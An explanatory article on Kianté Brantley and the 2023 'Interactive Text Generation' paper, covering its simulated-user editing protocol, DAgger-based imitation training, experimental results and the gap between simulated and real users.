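# Kianté Brantley and interactive text generation with simulated users

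## The writing task, the simulated user and Brantley's part in the project

Interactive text generation is a task for language models, and a way of training them, in which a model and a user take turns editing a draft until it is close to the text the user wants. *Interactive Text Generation* (Faltings, Galley and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. One of the paper's eight authors is Kianté Brantley, a computer scientist now at Harvard who works on systems that learn from feedback. During training, a program plays the user instead of a real person. It has a copy of the finished text and gives the model only a few words of it at a time.

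The task addresses a problem with most research on text generation at the time, in which a model received a prompt and had to produce the whole text in one step. Prompts leave out details. Someone who asks for a sentence of news about the Large Hadron Collider may want to report that it is restarting or that it has broken down, and the request doesn't specify which. A better model doesn't help much, because only the user knows what was left out. More training data can show a model which sentences are common, but not which one this user wants. The user has to supply the missing details, either in a longer request up front or in corrections along the way.

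Faltings and colleagues rely on corrections because a user's words help more when the user can see what the model already has right. Their opening illustration compares two systems that each get exactly three words from the user. One gets all three before it starts writing, while the other gets them between drafts. Once "NASA" is in the draft, a language model can work out "spacecraft", so the user can provide "Monday" instead, which no model could have guessed.

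Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of fitting a model to people's wishes. People judge sample outputs, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This captures what people tend to like, but not what a particular user wants from a particular text.

### Brantley and the project

Brantley took his doctorate at the University of Maryland under Hal Daumé III and then worked at Cornell as a postdoctoral associate with Thorsten Joachims. He is now an assistant professor at Harvard and an investigator at its Kempner Institute. According to the institute's profile, *Kianté Brantley*, he aims to address the "misalignment issues" of systems built on foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses) with algorithms that learn from interactive feedback. The profile doesn't define "misalignment", but in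 *Learning from Interaction*, the abstract of a talk at Princeton, Brantley (2024) traces some of the trouble to developers training a system on data collected beforehand and then using it where it has to interact. A model trained only to write in one step has this problem when a user wants to revise.

On his website, Brantley names imitation learning and interactive learning as his subjects. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy what an expert would do. A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

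Little is recorded about what Brantley contributed to this project. Brantley (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a 2021 internship at Microsoft Research in Redmond, hosted by Yizhe Zhang, Michel Galley and Bill Dolan, all co-authors of the 2023 paper. An older CV by Brantley dates the internship to May through August 2021 and lists the same three people as his mentors. The first version of the paper, from March 2023, places the work at Microsoft Research, though Brantley's affiliation by then was Cornell. He very probably came to the project through the internship, but neither CV mentions a link between the two.

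He was fourth in the author list of that first version and third in the final one, which Faltings and colleagues published in December 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. He is not a corresponding author, and the paper doesn't state who did what. His earlier publications include several on imitation learning and one from 2019, cited in the 2023 paper, on generating text in an order other than left to right. One can only guess from these publications that the imitation learning was his share. In *Kianté Brantley Bio*, Brantley lists four representative publications, and this paper is not among them. The ideas and results below are the joint work of all eight authors.

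### The forerunner

The idea of writing by repeated editing predates Brantley's involvement. In *Text Editing by Command* (2020), Faltings, Galley and colleagues criticised one-step generation and proposed that a user steer the text with commands such as "add years in office". The paper appeared at a conference in 2021. Brantley was not among its seven authors, four of whom later co-wrote *Interactive Text Generation*.

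To train such an editor, they needed examples of commands and the edits that carry them out. They extracted nearly 12 million single-sentence edits from Wikipedia's revision history. Wikipedia editors usually leave a short comment on what they changed, and these comments were used as the commands. A search engine supplied background text where the model could find facts such as a date or a nationality. With all of this information, the model reproduced the human editor's sentence exactly in 30% of test cases, compared with 20% when the command was left out.

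All of this concerns one command and one edit. Faltings and colleagues also printed a longer session, in which four commands turn a false sentence about a tennis player named Geoff Hinton into a correct one about the computer scientist. They presented it as an illustration, not a result, and warned that a model that does well on one turn may not do well over several, because each edit depends on the ones before it.

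Recorded edits don't help much with this problem because they show only what a person did to a text that another person wrote. They include no reactions to the model's drafts, so the model can't learn from them what happens after its own mistakes. Learning that requires a user who responds to each draft during training. Training takes a very large number of exchanges, and hiring people for them would be slow and expensive, so the user is simulated.

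### The protocol

Each run of the task starts from a goal text $G$, the text that the user wants. The simulated user has $G$; the agent, which is the model that edits the draft, does not. (The paper also calls the simulated user the "oracle".) A function $s$ measures how close a draft is to $G$, with 1 as the mark of a perfect match, and a small number $\delta$ sets how much of a gap is tolerable. The first draft, $A_0$, is blank. Then, for rounds $h = 1, 2, \dots, H$:

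1. The simulated user compares the current draft $A_{h-1}$ with $G$. If $s(A_{h-1}; G) > 1 - \delta$, the draft is good enough and the session stops.
2. Otherwise the simulated user makes a few edits towards $G$, which gives the draft $U_h$.
3. The agent looks at $U_h$, tries to infer what the user is after, and edits it into $A_h$.

If $\delta$ is 0.1, for instance, the session ends as soon as a draft scores above 0.9. If no draft does, it ends after $H$ rounds.

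The two measures of success are how close the last draft is to the goal and how many rounds it took to get there. The number of rounds matters because an agent could hand back the user's draft unchanged every time and still reach the goal, given enough rounds. The simulated user would keep adding a few correct words per round until the draft matched $G$ perfectly, and the user would have written all of it. The authors want the model to do most of the writing, and they compare the user to a client who gives a freelance writer instructions, or an advisor who comments now and then on a student's paper.

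Faltings and colleagues give every system they compare the same edit budget, which is the total number of edits the simulated user may make. Without this limit, the interactive agent could have an unfair advantage over ordinary systems, because it gets help from a simulated user that has the answer. A system that writes in one step gets the same number of edits, all at the start. Any difference in quality then has to come from the turn-taking, since neither kind of system has received more information about $G$. This is a stricter test than most demonstrations of interactive tools, in which the interactive version gets more input.

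### The simulated user

The simulated user communicates only by editing. An edit has a location in the draft, an operation (insert, delete or substitute) and, unless it is a deletion, a word. The agent's changes can be broken down into the same kinds of operation. To move a word, the user would have to delete it in one place and insert it in another.

To find the edits that would turn a draft into $G$, the program first computes a word alignment, which matches the words of the two texts. It places the draft above $G$ and adds blanks to either text until both have the same length, keeping the words in order. Each column then shows which edit is needed, if any. A blank above a word means an insertion, a word above a blank means a deletion, and two different words mean a substitution. Two identical words are a match and need no edit.

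Two texts have many possible alignments, and the choice affects what the agent sees. The standard choice is the alignment with the fewest edits, which gives the Levenshtein distance. Faltings and colleagues rejected it because the resulting edits often look unlike anything a person would do. Suppose the draft is "the physicist spoke" and the goal is "the scientist Marie Curie spoke". Matching "physicist" with "scientist" takes three edits, one substitution and two insertions, but so does matching it with "Marie" or "Curie". Counting edits therefore can't distinguish these alignments, though a human editor would readily match "physicist" with "scientist".

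So the authors score each pair of words by similarity of meaning. They run both texts through BERT, a language model that turns every word into a list of numbers depending on its context, and take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. The best alignment is the one with the highest total. Trying out every alignment would take far too long, but dynamic programming finds the best one by building it up from shorter pieces. Let $M(i,j)$ be the highest total for the first $i$ words of the draft, $x_1 \dots x_i$, and the first $j$ words of the goal, $y_1 \dots y_j$. In the standard form of the method,

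$$M(i,j) = \max \begin{cases} M(i-1,j-1) + \mathrm{sim}(x_i, y_j) \\ M(i-1,j) + \mathrm{sim}(x_i, \text{blank}) \\ M(i,j-1) + \mathrm{sim}(\text{blank}, y_j) \end{cases}$$

The first line pairs the last word of the draft with the last word of the goal, the second deletes the draft's last word, and the third inserts the goal's last word. The program fills in a table of these values, starting with the shortest pieces, and then traces back the choices that led to the final entry.

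This yields every edit needed to reach $G$. If the simulated user made all of them at once, the agent would have nothing left to do, so the user makes only a few per round. The program ranks edits by the word's inverse document frequency (IDF), which is higher for words that occur in fewer documents, so "hadron" would rank far above "after". Rare words are favored because they narrow down the subject, and the model can usually supply common words by itself.

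Rarity alone makes for an odd user, though. It would jump around and drop in keywords from the end of a text whose beginning is still missing. The authors therefore added restrictions:

- An **adjacent** edit has to sit next to a match, a word on which draft and goal already agree. This keeps the user near the part of the text that exists.
- **Contiguous** edits have to form an unbroken run, as when a person types a phrase in one place.
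- **Whole-word** editing stops the user from inserting fragments. Language models handle text in tokens, which are often only pieces of words, and without this rule the user might type half a name.

The experiments switch the first two on and off, with some effect on the scores.

The main attraction of this setup is its simplicity. Researchers on dialogue systems have long found it hard to build a convincing simulated conversation partner. Such a program has to predict what a person would say next and how they would phrase it, and respond sensibly to any reply, with no reference text to check against. The simulated user here only compares the words of the agent's draft with those of the goal text $G$, so every edit it makes is a step towards the goal, however strange the draft is. Any existing sentence can serve as a goal text, so nobody has to collect records of people at work.

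This setup assumes that people know what they want from the start. The simulated user has the finished text, $G$, throughout, and its goal never changes. In *Text Editing by Command*, however, Faltings and colleagues had argued that people write several drafts partly to find out what they want to say, and that their requirements shift as they read what the system gives them. A fixed $G$ leaves that out completely and covers only the case where users know what they want but their request failed to convey it. The 2023 paper mentions that the simulation could use several goal texts, or a score that depends on no goal text, provided the user's drafts still carry information about what is wanted. Neither variant lets the user's wishes change partway through.

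### The Large Hadron Collider example

Faltings and colleagues print two complete sessions, which they say they selected at random apart from screening out potentially offensive ones. The goal text in one is "The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) begins again after a two-year shutdown."

In the first round, the simulated user puts "(LHC)" on the blank page. The agent builds a sentence around it: "Curators at the Mars Space Telescope (LHC) will launch in space the next month." The sentence is mostly grammatical, but its only connection to the goal may be that it is about science.

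The simulated user now replaces "Curators" with "The Large". The agent removes the Mars telescope and the launch, and produces "The Large X-ray Telescope (LHC) is located in the Atlantic." In the third round, the user replaces "the Atlantic" with "two-year shutdown", so the draft reads "is located in two-year shutdown". The agent changes this to "will end a two-year shutdown", which is very nearly the intended news, but the name is still wrong and now includes "Mars Telescope". In the fourth round, the user supplies "Hadron Collider", the agent deletes and then restores the words "end a", and the session finishes with "The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) will end a two-year shutdown."

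The final sentence describes the same event as the goal, and the agent inferred that the shutdown would end without seeing "begins", "again" or "after". However, the simulated user typed seven of the goal's eleven words, and the agent added only "will end a".

The last two of those seven words also seem wasted. After the second round the draft contained both "The Large" and "(LHC)", and a strong language model would have filled in "Hadron Collider" from that, just as it would get "spacecraft" from "NASA". The agent here, a small model with at most about 400 million parameters, filled in a telescope instead. So the user had to use part of the edit budget on a phrase the abbreviation already implied, and never got to "begins again".

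## How the editing models learn by imitation

The simplest way to train an agent for this task would be to take finished sentences, delete some words and have the model put them back. Every word left in such a draft is correct, but in a real session that is only true of the first round. From the second round on, the draft also contains whatever the agent wrote in the round before, and much of that may be wrong. A model trained only on correct fragments has had no practice removing errors.

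The same problem comes up whenever a learner copies recordings of an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) explained how the errors add up in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into. A single mistake can put the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it has learned nothing, and it may then go on making mistakes until the end. Over $T$ steps, the total can therefore grow as $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case, rather than $T\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is 4 mistakes instead of 0.2.

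They showed this with a racing game on a track that floats in space. A person drove, and a program learned to steer from the recorded laps. It kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and didn't teach it how to recover. Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program drives, and the person supplies the right steering for each situation it gets into. The program then trains on these examples together with all the earlier ones. After 15 rounds of this, it no longer fell off.

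### DAgger on drafts

Faltings and colleagues apply DAgger to whole rounds of editing, so one action is one complete new draft. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the agent's policy, $\pi_E$ for the expert's and $\beta$ for the expert's share, which starts at 1. Each iteration goes like this:

1. Mix the two policies into $\pi = \beta\pi_E + (1-\beta)\pi_\theta$. In each round, the expert writes the draft with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the agent does.
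2. Draw goal texts from the training sentences and run the protocol on each, with $\pi$ in the agent's place.
3. Collect 10,000 of the situations reached and add them to the data from earlier iterations.
4. Train $\pi_\theta$ on all the data to produce $G$ from each situation.
5. Multiply $\beta$ by 0.9.

The authors ran 600 iterations and skipped the last step during a warm-up of 300. The training minimizes the loss

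$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{G}\,\mathbb{E}_{S_h \sim \pi}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(G \mid S_h)\right],$$

where $S_h$ is the history of drafts up to round $h$. The term in brackets is zero if the agent is certain to write $G$, and it grows as the probability of $G$ shrinks. A full history would be too long for the model, so the agent gets only the last three drafts, merged into one text with labels for the words that each side inserted or deleted. Words from the user keep their label for the whole session, because the agent should hardly ever delete them.

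In the Large Hadron Collider session, the draft began "The Large at the Mars Space Telescope" after the user's second turn. That text wouldn't appear in a collection of news articles, and deleting words from an article wouldn't produce it. If it came up in training, DAgger would add it to the data, paired with the sentence about the collider's restart, and the agent would practice turning the draft into that sentence.

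### An expert that has the answer

The expert is trivial because it outputs $G$ whatever the draft looks like. The program already has the answer and copies it out, so nobody has to judge each draft the way a person had to judge the right steering for every image in the racing game.

A draft equal to $G$ ends the session, so $\beta$, the expert's share, has the unusual role of controlling how long sessions last. During the warm-up, $\beta = 1$ and every session stops after one round. The agent therefore sees only the user's first few words on a blank page and learns to build a sentence around them, which is ordinary one-step generation. After seven reductions, $\beta$ is just under 0.5 and about a quarter of sessions reach a third round. After 22, it is below 0.1 and most new drafts contain the agent's own earlier writing.

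The agent can't copy this expert exactly, because it doesn't have $G$, and many goal texts are compatible with "(LHC)" on a blank page. The loss is lowest when the probability the agent gives each sentence matches how often that sentence is the goal in such a situation. So the agent learns to guess likely goals, and the user's edits narrow down the possibilities.

It also makes DAgger's theoretical guarantee weak here. Ross and colleagues proved that, for a well-behaved class of losses, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to $T$ and to the error of the best policy the learner could have learned. Even the best policy has a large error when the expert has information that the learner lacks.

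According to a footnote in the first version of the paper, which the final version omits, the trivial expert may not be the best one to copy. An agent that always tries to write all of $G$ will write a lot of text it has low confidence in, and the user then has to waste edits fixing it. Training doesn't teach the agent to hold back, because the expert never does. Given only "(LHC)", the agent wrote a full sentence about a space telescope, when a more careful one might have added a word or two and waited.

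Faltings and colleagues kept this expert anyway because it is simple and doesn't require them to design a reward. A reward would have to weigh the penalty for an extra round against the benefit of a closer match to the goal, and the agent would have to learn from it by trial and error. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), a survey of the field, lists not needing a reward as a primary advantage of imitation learning. The survey's main reservation is that the method needs many good demonstrations, but that isn't a problem here because any sentence can be used to produce them.

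Knowing the target text also makes the search much smaller, as Welleck, Brantley and colleagues (2019) had pointed out in *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation*. Their expert proposes only words from the target. For a 12-word sentence and their vocabulary of about 20,000 words, this reduces the number of possible word sequences from about $4 \times 10^{51}$ to about $9 \times 10^{12}$. Learning from a reward alone would not use this information.

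### Two designs for the agent

Two kinds of agent learned this way, both built on BART, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

The first is a sequence-to-sequence model, which reads the history and writes the new draft from scratch, left to right. The probability of $G$ is then a plain product over its words $g_1, g_2, \dots$:

$$\pi_\theta(G \mid S_h) = \prod_i \pi_\theta(g_i \mid g_1 \dots g_{i-1}, S_h)$$

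Training is therefore easy, and so is generation, because standard methods exist for it. But the model has to reproduce all the other words to change one. Writing left to right also works poorly for keywords that belong in the middle or at the end of a sentence.

The second design, the token editing model, changes the user's draft one edit at a time, much as the simulated user does. A shared network processes the draft, and four small networks use its output to choose the edit: whether to stop, where to edit, whether to insert, delete or substitute, and which word to put in. The probability of an edit is the product of the probabilities of these four choices (three for a deletion, which adds no word), each depending on the choices before it. After each edit, the model repeats the process on the changed draft.

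### Many routes to the same text

The loss depends on the probability of $G$, which is hard to compute for the token editing model because many sequences of edits produce the same text. Suppose the user's draft is "the man" and the goal is "the man and the dog". The word alignment gives three insertions, "and", "the" and "dog", which the model can make in $3! = 6$ orders. With ten edits, there are 3.6 million orders. The probability of the goal text is the sum over all these orders and over infinitely many longer sequences, such as those that insert a word and delete it again.

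Faltings and colleagues replace the sum with a bound that they can estimate. They first drop the detours and keep only the $M!$ orders of the $M$ edits in the alignment. This can only lower the total, and probably not by much, since most detours should be unlikely. Write $p_\sigma$ for the probability that the model makes the edits in order $\sigma$ and then stops. Since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality),

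$$\log \pi_\theta(G \mid S_h) \;\ge\; \log \sum_\sigma p_\sigma \;\ge\; \log M! + \frac{1}{M!}\sum_\sigma \log p_\sigma .$$

With the sign reversed, the right-hand side is an upper limit on the loss, and training pushes that limit down.

The bound is closer to the loss when the model spreads probability more evenly across the six orders. If each order has probability 0.01, they add up to 0.06. The loss is then $-\log 0.06 = 2.81$, and the bound equals the loss. If one order has probability 0.05 and the other five have 0.002 each, the sum and the loss are the same, but the bound is 3.89. Training therefore favors a model with no preferred order, even though a preference wouldn't harm the finished text.

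An average over millions of orders is still too much to compute, but a random sample can estimate it. For this step the authors follow the derivation in *Blank Language Models* (2020), which presents a model that writes by filling in blanks and faces the same sum over orders. They put the edits in a random order, apply a random number of them, and train the model on whatever edits remain. Counting the decision to stop, a route with $M$ edits has $M+1$ steps. If $n$ correct edits remain, the sampled loss is

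$$-\frac{M+1}{n}\sum_{e} \log \pi_\theta(e \mid \text{current draft}, S_h),$$

summed over those $n$ edits. In the example, $M + 1 = 4$. Say the sample has already inserted "and", so the draft is "the man and". Two edits remain, and each gets a weight of $4/2 = 2$. With no edits applied yet, the three candidates would get $4/3$ each. Once all three are in place, only stopping is correct, and it gets a weight of 4. Dividing by $n$ averages over the edits that could come next, and multiplying by 4 makes up for looking at only one of the four steps.

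### Mistakes within a round

DAgger prepares the agent for bad drafts from earlier rounds. But the token editing model may make dozens of edits within one round, and the sampling just described only trains it on drafts that correct edits produce on the way to $G$. A wrong insertion halfway through would again leave it with a kind of draft it wasn't trained on.

As the program builds a route from the user's draft to $G$, it sometimes makes a random edit in place of a correct one so that the model learns to fix mistakes. It then computes a new alignment and continues from there. The main setup has a noise level of 0.3, so about three edits in ten are random. If a random edit turns "the man and" into "the man and seven", the correct edits now include deleting "seven", and the model learns to do that.

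Random edits only crudely approximate the mistakes a language model makes. DAgger has the model supply the errors itself between rounds, but the first version of the paper reports that this made things worse. Many good sentences can fit the few words a user provides. If the model continues "the man" with "and his son", the continuation is good, but the training example treats it as an error because its goal has a dog in it. The model learned from such cases to erase its own edits, so it kept writing and deleting. Faltings and colleagues saw this by reading outputs and don't give a measurement. Some of this habit may remain in the collider session, where the agent deleted "end a" and typed it again.

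The paper doesn't discuss why the agent's own drafts help between rounds but hurt within one. A likely reason is that the user provides new information between rounds. If the user has just typed "dog", for example, the agent has grounds to delete "his son". Within a round, the agent gets no new information about the goal, so it has no reason to delete a sentence that was plausible earlier.

### Choosing the finished draft

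The trained model picks each edit at random from the ten it considers most probable, because a single very unlikely edit can spoil everything after it. Stopping needs more care because the model can remove a wrong word later, but it can't correct anything once it has stopped. The risk of stopping too soon also builds up over many edits. With a 2% chance at every step, a third of all 20-edit sequences would end early.

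To keep the model from stopping by chance, the program continues editing until the model's probability of stopping exceeds 0.95 or it has made 64 edits. It then returns the draft with the highest stopping probability. For example, a model editing "the man" into "the man and the dog" may first produce "the man the dog". A well-trained model gives that draft a low stopping probability, so the program is unlikely to return it.

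### Brantley's earlier papers on imitation

Two earlier papers with Brantley as an author use many of the same methods. In the 2019 paper, Welleck and colleagues trained a model to write a sentence in any order. It might start "how are you?" with "are", then add "how" on the left and "you?" on the right. The expert has access to the whole sentence and accepts any word that belongs in the gap. As in the 2023 paper, the model can produce the same text in many ways, which makes the text's probability intractable to compute, and one variant has a separate output for deciding when to end.

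The losses are also similar. The 2019 paper's simplest expert gives equal probability to every word that would be correct next, and the model learns to match it. The token editing model's sampled loss has the same form, apart from the factor $M+1$, with edits in place of words. Welleck and colleagues found this expert hard to imitate because it has no preferred order. They got better results by gradually shifting its weight towards the correct words that the model already favored. In German-to-English translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 21.4 to 23.3, though an ordinary left-to-right model scored 28.0. The 2023 paper kept the equal weights.

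The 2019 model could only insert, had no user to respond to, and trained only on situations the expert had produced. Preliminary experiments with situations the learner had produced gave worse results. The 2019 paper left for future work how to learn when to stop and how to design an expert that still gives good guidance after a mistake. The 2023 paper addresses both, with its rule for choosing a draft and with an expert whose answer is $G$ however bad the draft is.

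*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) tries to modify DAgger to need fewer expert answers. DAgger needs the expert's answer in every situation the learner reaches, which is a lot of work if the expert is a person. The paper's algorithm, LEAQI, also uses a readily available but unreliable source of answers, such as a small dictionary. When the learner is unsure, a second model predicts whether the expert would disagree with this source, and LEAQI usually asks the expert only if the model predicts disagreement. LEAQI sometimes asks the expert even when the model predicts agreement, because otherwise its missed disagreements would never be discovered. On three tasks, including finding names in English text and tagging parts of speech in Greek, LEAQI needed far fewer expert answers than plain DAgger for similar or better accuracy.

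All three tasks consist of labelling the words of an existing text, so LEAQI doesn't generate any text. Like the 2023 paper, it uses the DAgger loop and a program that stands in for the human during training. The problem it solves doesn't arise in interactive text generation as long as the user is simulated, because the expert's answers require no human effort. With real users the problem would be severe, because DAgger would need them to supply the entire finished text for each draft.

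## What the experiments found and whether it carries over to real users

Faltings and colleagues found that a model writes modestly better text when it receives a simulated user's edits over several rounds than when it receives the same number of edits all at once. They did not run any tests with real people making the edits.

### The setup

The goal texts are single sentences of fewer than 64 tokens, taken from the summaries of news articles in CNN/DailyMail, a widely used dataset. About 1 million are for training and 55,000 for testing. The authors chose summary sentences because they mostly make sense without the rest of the article. The agents use BART in two sizes, with 140 million and 400 million parameters, both tiny and old by today's standards. One graphics card with 16 GB of memory was enough to train them.

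In the main comparison, the simulated user makes six edits, either all at once on the blank page, three in each of two rounds, or two in each of three rounds. The agent writes a new draft after each batch, and only the last draft counts.

Five automatic metrics compare that draft with the goal. The versions of BLEU and ROUGE used here depend on how many single words the two texts share, and chrF depends on shared runs of characters. BLEURT is the score from a model trained to predict human ratings. BARTScore is based on the probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given the other.

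### What three rounds gained over one

With three rounds instead of one, BLEU rose by about 7 points on a scale of 100 and BLEURT by about 4. The paper's text also reports a gain of about 5 points in BERTScore, but BERTScore isn't in the paper's list of metrics or its charts. The charts show BARTScore, but its axis only runs from 0.01 to 0.04, so it can't have risen by 5 points. The 5-point gain may have been in ROUGE or chrF.

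The axes for the other four metrics run from 0.35 to 0.55, so even the best drafts were still far from their goals, which isn't surprising with only six edits for a whole sentence.

The token editing model did better than the sequence-to-sequence model, though the paper calls the difference "not staggering". The sequence-to-sequence model tended to write sentences that were too short, which lowers its scores. To remove this as a possible explanation for the difference, the researchers tuned a setting that rewards longer output, which brought the systems' average lengths within 6% of each other.

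For the final version of the paper, Faltings and colleagues also asked people to compare the outputs. They took 1,000 test sentences and had the larger token editing model write each one twice, once in three rounds and once in one. Five paid online workers judged each pair:

| | Preferred three rounds | No difference | Preferred one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the goal in meaning | 53.5% | 9.6% | 36.9% |
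| More fluent | 40.9% | 15.1% | 44.0% |

The difference in meaning is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-7}$), but most of these preferences were mild. Only 10.9% of judgments rated the three-round text "definitely superior" in meaning, against 6.7% for the one-round text. The small loss in fluency is less certain ($p = 0.037$), and the authors suspect it comes from rewriting the text several times. The judges only read finished sentences, so their ratings don't show what it is like to write with the system.

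### Boeing and the Russian spacecraft

Besides the collider session, the paper includes another that shows how a draft can keep invented content. The session's goal text begins "Progress 59 spacecraft will re-enter Earth's atmosphere in a week" and ends by naming Russia's space agency as the source.

The simulated user starts with "Progress 59 re-enter". The agent treats "progress" as an ordinary noun and writes about someone with a 59 per cent chance to re-enter the EU, which is a reasonable guess from three words. The user then adds "spacecraft will", and the agent correctly changes "EU" to "Earth", but it keeps the ordinary sense of "progress" and now has "59 million" in the sentence. In the third round the agent adds Boeing, which has nothing to do with the story, and replaces the user's "Earth's" with "NASA's", even though it was supposed to learn to almost never remove the user's words.

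In the fourth round, the user uses its edits on "Russia space agency" and leaves "Boeing" in place. The session ends with "Progress comes as Boeing's 59 spacecraft will re-enter Earth spacecraft", attributed to Russia's space agency. The draft now contains a false claim about an American company and still lacks the one-week deadline.

A person would probably have deleted "Boeing" as soon as it appeared. The simulated user ranks its edits by how rare the words are, and doesn't treat a false statement as worse than a missing detail. BLEU doesn't either. Eight of the final draft's fourteen words also occur in the goal, and "Boeing's" lowers the score no more than "comes" does.

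### Equal edits are not equal information

Faltings and colleagues argue that the gain comes only from interactivity, because the model receives the same amount of information in both cases. Their claim about interactivity is mostly right, but the amount of information is not the same.

In the first round, the user picks its edits before the agent has written anything, so six edits give the agent six words in their correct order. In later rounds the user first compares the agent's draft with the goal, so it can skip whatever the agent has already guessed. Later edits can also reveal more than a new word. Replacing "EU" with "Earth" adds a word and shows the agent that the old one was wrong. A deletion reveals less, because it uses part of the budget without adding a word. The edit budget is a fair measure of how much the user types, but two users who type the same amount can convey different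 amounts of information.

The gain is still real, since choosing better edits after seeing a draft is one of the main reasons to take turns. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of a well-informed user from the benefit of a model that revises well. One way to separate them would be to take the words the user chose during a three-round session and give them to the model all at once. If the result was just as good, the choice of words would explain the gain. Faltings and colleagues don't report such a test.

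The main comparison may also have favored the three-round system if the user's edits had to be contiguous, which the paper doesn't specify. Under that rule, the one-round system would have received a single run of six neighboring words, while the three-round system could have received three pairs from different parts of the sentence. Neighboring words are easier to predict from each other, so the single run would give the system less information. The rule may well have been off, since the first three words in the spacecraft session aren't neighbors in the goal.

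The experiment also doesn't measure whether taking turns saves the user time. The number of rounds is one of the task's two measures of success, but the authors fixed it in advance. A user who takes three turns has to read two intermediate drafts, and the edit budget doesn't count reading. In the spacecraft session the user typed at least nine of the goal's fourteen words, about the same share as in the collider session. Anyone who already had these sentences in mind could have typed them faster. Any savings in effort would have to come from longer texts, which the authors left for later work.

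### One model, tested three ways

The first version of the paper compares "the performance of our model given different levels of interactivity", so the authors trained each model once and varied only how it received the six edits in the test. The public code, Microsoft's *interactivetextgeneration* (2022), supports this reading, because its instructions reproduce the main experiments by running an evaluation script with different settings. The abstract, however, compares models trained interactively with "their non-interactive counterparts", which sounds like two sets of models.

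Because the same model produced both results, the gain can't come from chance differences between two separately trained models. But the one-round result comes from a model that spent much of its training on later rounds. A model of the same size trained only to turn six words into a sentence might have done better. The comparison therefore supports the claim that an interactive model benefits from interaction, but it doesn't establish that interactive training beats ordinary training.

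The authors could easily have run the missing control by keeping the expert's share $\beta$ at 1 throughout, as in the warm-up, so that every training session stopped after one round. They tried multiplying $\beta$ by 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 after each iteration, but report no run in which it stayed at 1.

Other researchers could still do this with the public code, which has a license that allows almost any use and includes scripts to rebuild the data and train the models. They would have to train the models themselves. The first version of the paper promises trained models, but the 227-kilobyte repository is far too small to contain them, and its instructions don't mention a download.

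### Changing the simulated user

Faltings and colleagues also varied parts of the setup one at a time. These tests use four rounds of three edits, or twelve in total, so the scores are higher than in the main comparison. The standard model trains with an unrestricted user, which makes the most informative edits anywhere in the text. The test then uses a more realistic user whose edits must be contiguous, and adjacent to a word that is already right. The table shows BLEU when the authors changed the user in training only or in the test only:

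| Restrictions on the simulated user | Changed in training | Changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Contiguous | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Adjacent | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The paper's first version claims that performance "remains consistent with different user simulators" and takes this as a sign that the benchmark is robust. The BLEU scores in the right-hand column support this, but the other metrics varied more, with BLEURT between 0.69 and 0.75 and BARTScore between 0.14 and 0.19. All four users in the table are also versions of the same program. Each has the finished text, makes no typos and never changes its goal, so a model that does well with all four could still do badly with a person.

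Depending on the simulated user they trained with, the best and worst models differed by 16 points of BLEU, more than twice the gain from interaction in the main experiment. In a test with both restrictions on the user, the model that trained with neither scored 0.76, while the model that trained with both scored only 0.66, even though it had trained with the same kind of user. The authors suggest that models learn best from the most informative user. If a user types "Barack" and then "Obama", the second edit adds little because the model could have guessed it.

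Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. BLEU showed no steady trend as the share of random edits in training increased. It was 0.74 with no random edits, 0.78 at a noise level of 0.1, 0.73 at 0.2 and 0.76 at 0.3. The paper concludes that noise helps, but BLEU was slightly lower at 0.2 than with no noise, and there is no obvious reason why 0.2 should be worse than both 0.1 and 0.3. If training the same model twice can shift BLEU by 0.05, then the drops from 0.76 to 0.71 with the contiguous user and when $\beta$ fell fastest mean little. The losses of 0.10 and 0.16 with the adjacent rule are harder to attribute to chance.

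### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Faltings and colleagues acknowledge that real users may behave differently from their simulated user. They argue that the kinds of edits it makes are realistic, since people insert, delete and replace words all the time. But people may still choose different edits or make them at different times. Checking this would require records of people editing with the agent, which the researchers did not collect.

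Later studies have compared simulated users with real ones in conversations. Their simulators are language models that write messages, while the simulated user in interactive text generation only edits words, so their results apply here only by analogy.

The most favorable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). Brantley was not involved, but four of the nine authors (Galley, Baolin Peng, Weixin Cai and Jianfeng Gao) also worked on the 2023 paper. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on math problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts. They then had a language model play the user and checked whether the assistants got similar ratings. When the model had a detailed profile of the person to imitate, the correlation with human ratings was 0.77 for math and 0.70 for documents. Without the profile, it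 was 0.61 and 0.55.

A correlation of 0.7 is good enough for a rough ranking of assistants, at a small fraction of what human testers cost. But it applies to averages over groups of conversations, and individual users' ratings vary a lot. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases. The profiles also came from the real conversations, so the method first needs conversations with people. Dou and colleagues used simulators to grade finished assistants. A simulator that is good enough for grading can still work badly for training, because training gives the assistant many chances to adapt to the simulator's quirks.

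Zhou, Sun and colleagues are more critical in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, and had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same AI agent. On an index of how closely a user resembles people in behavior and judgment, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

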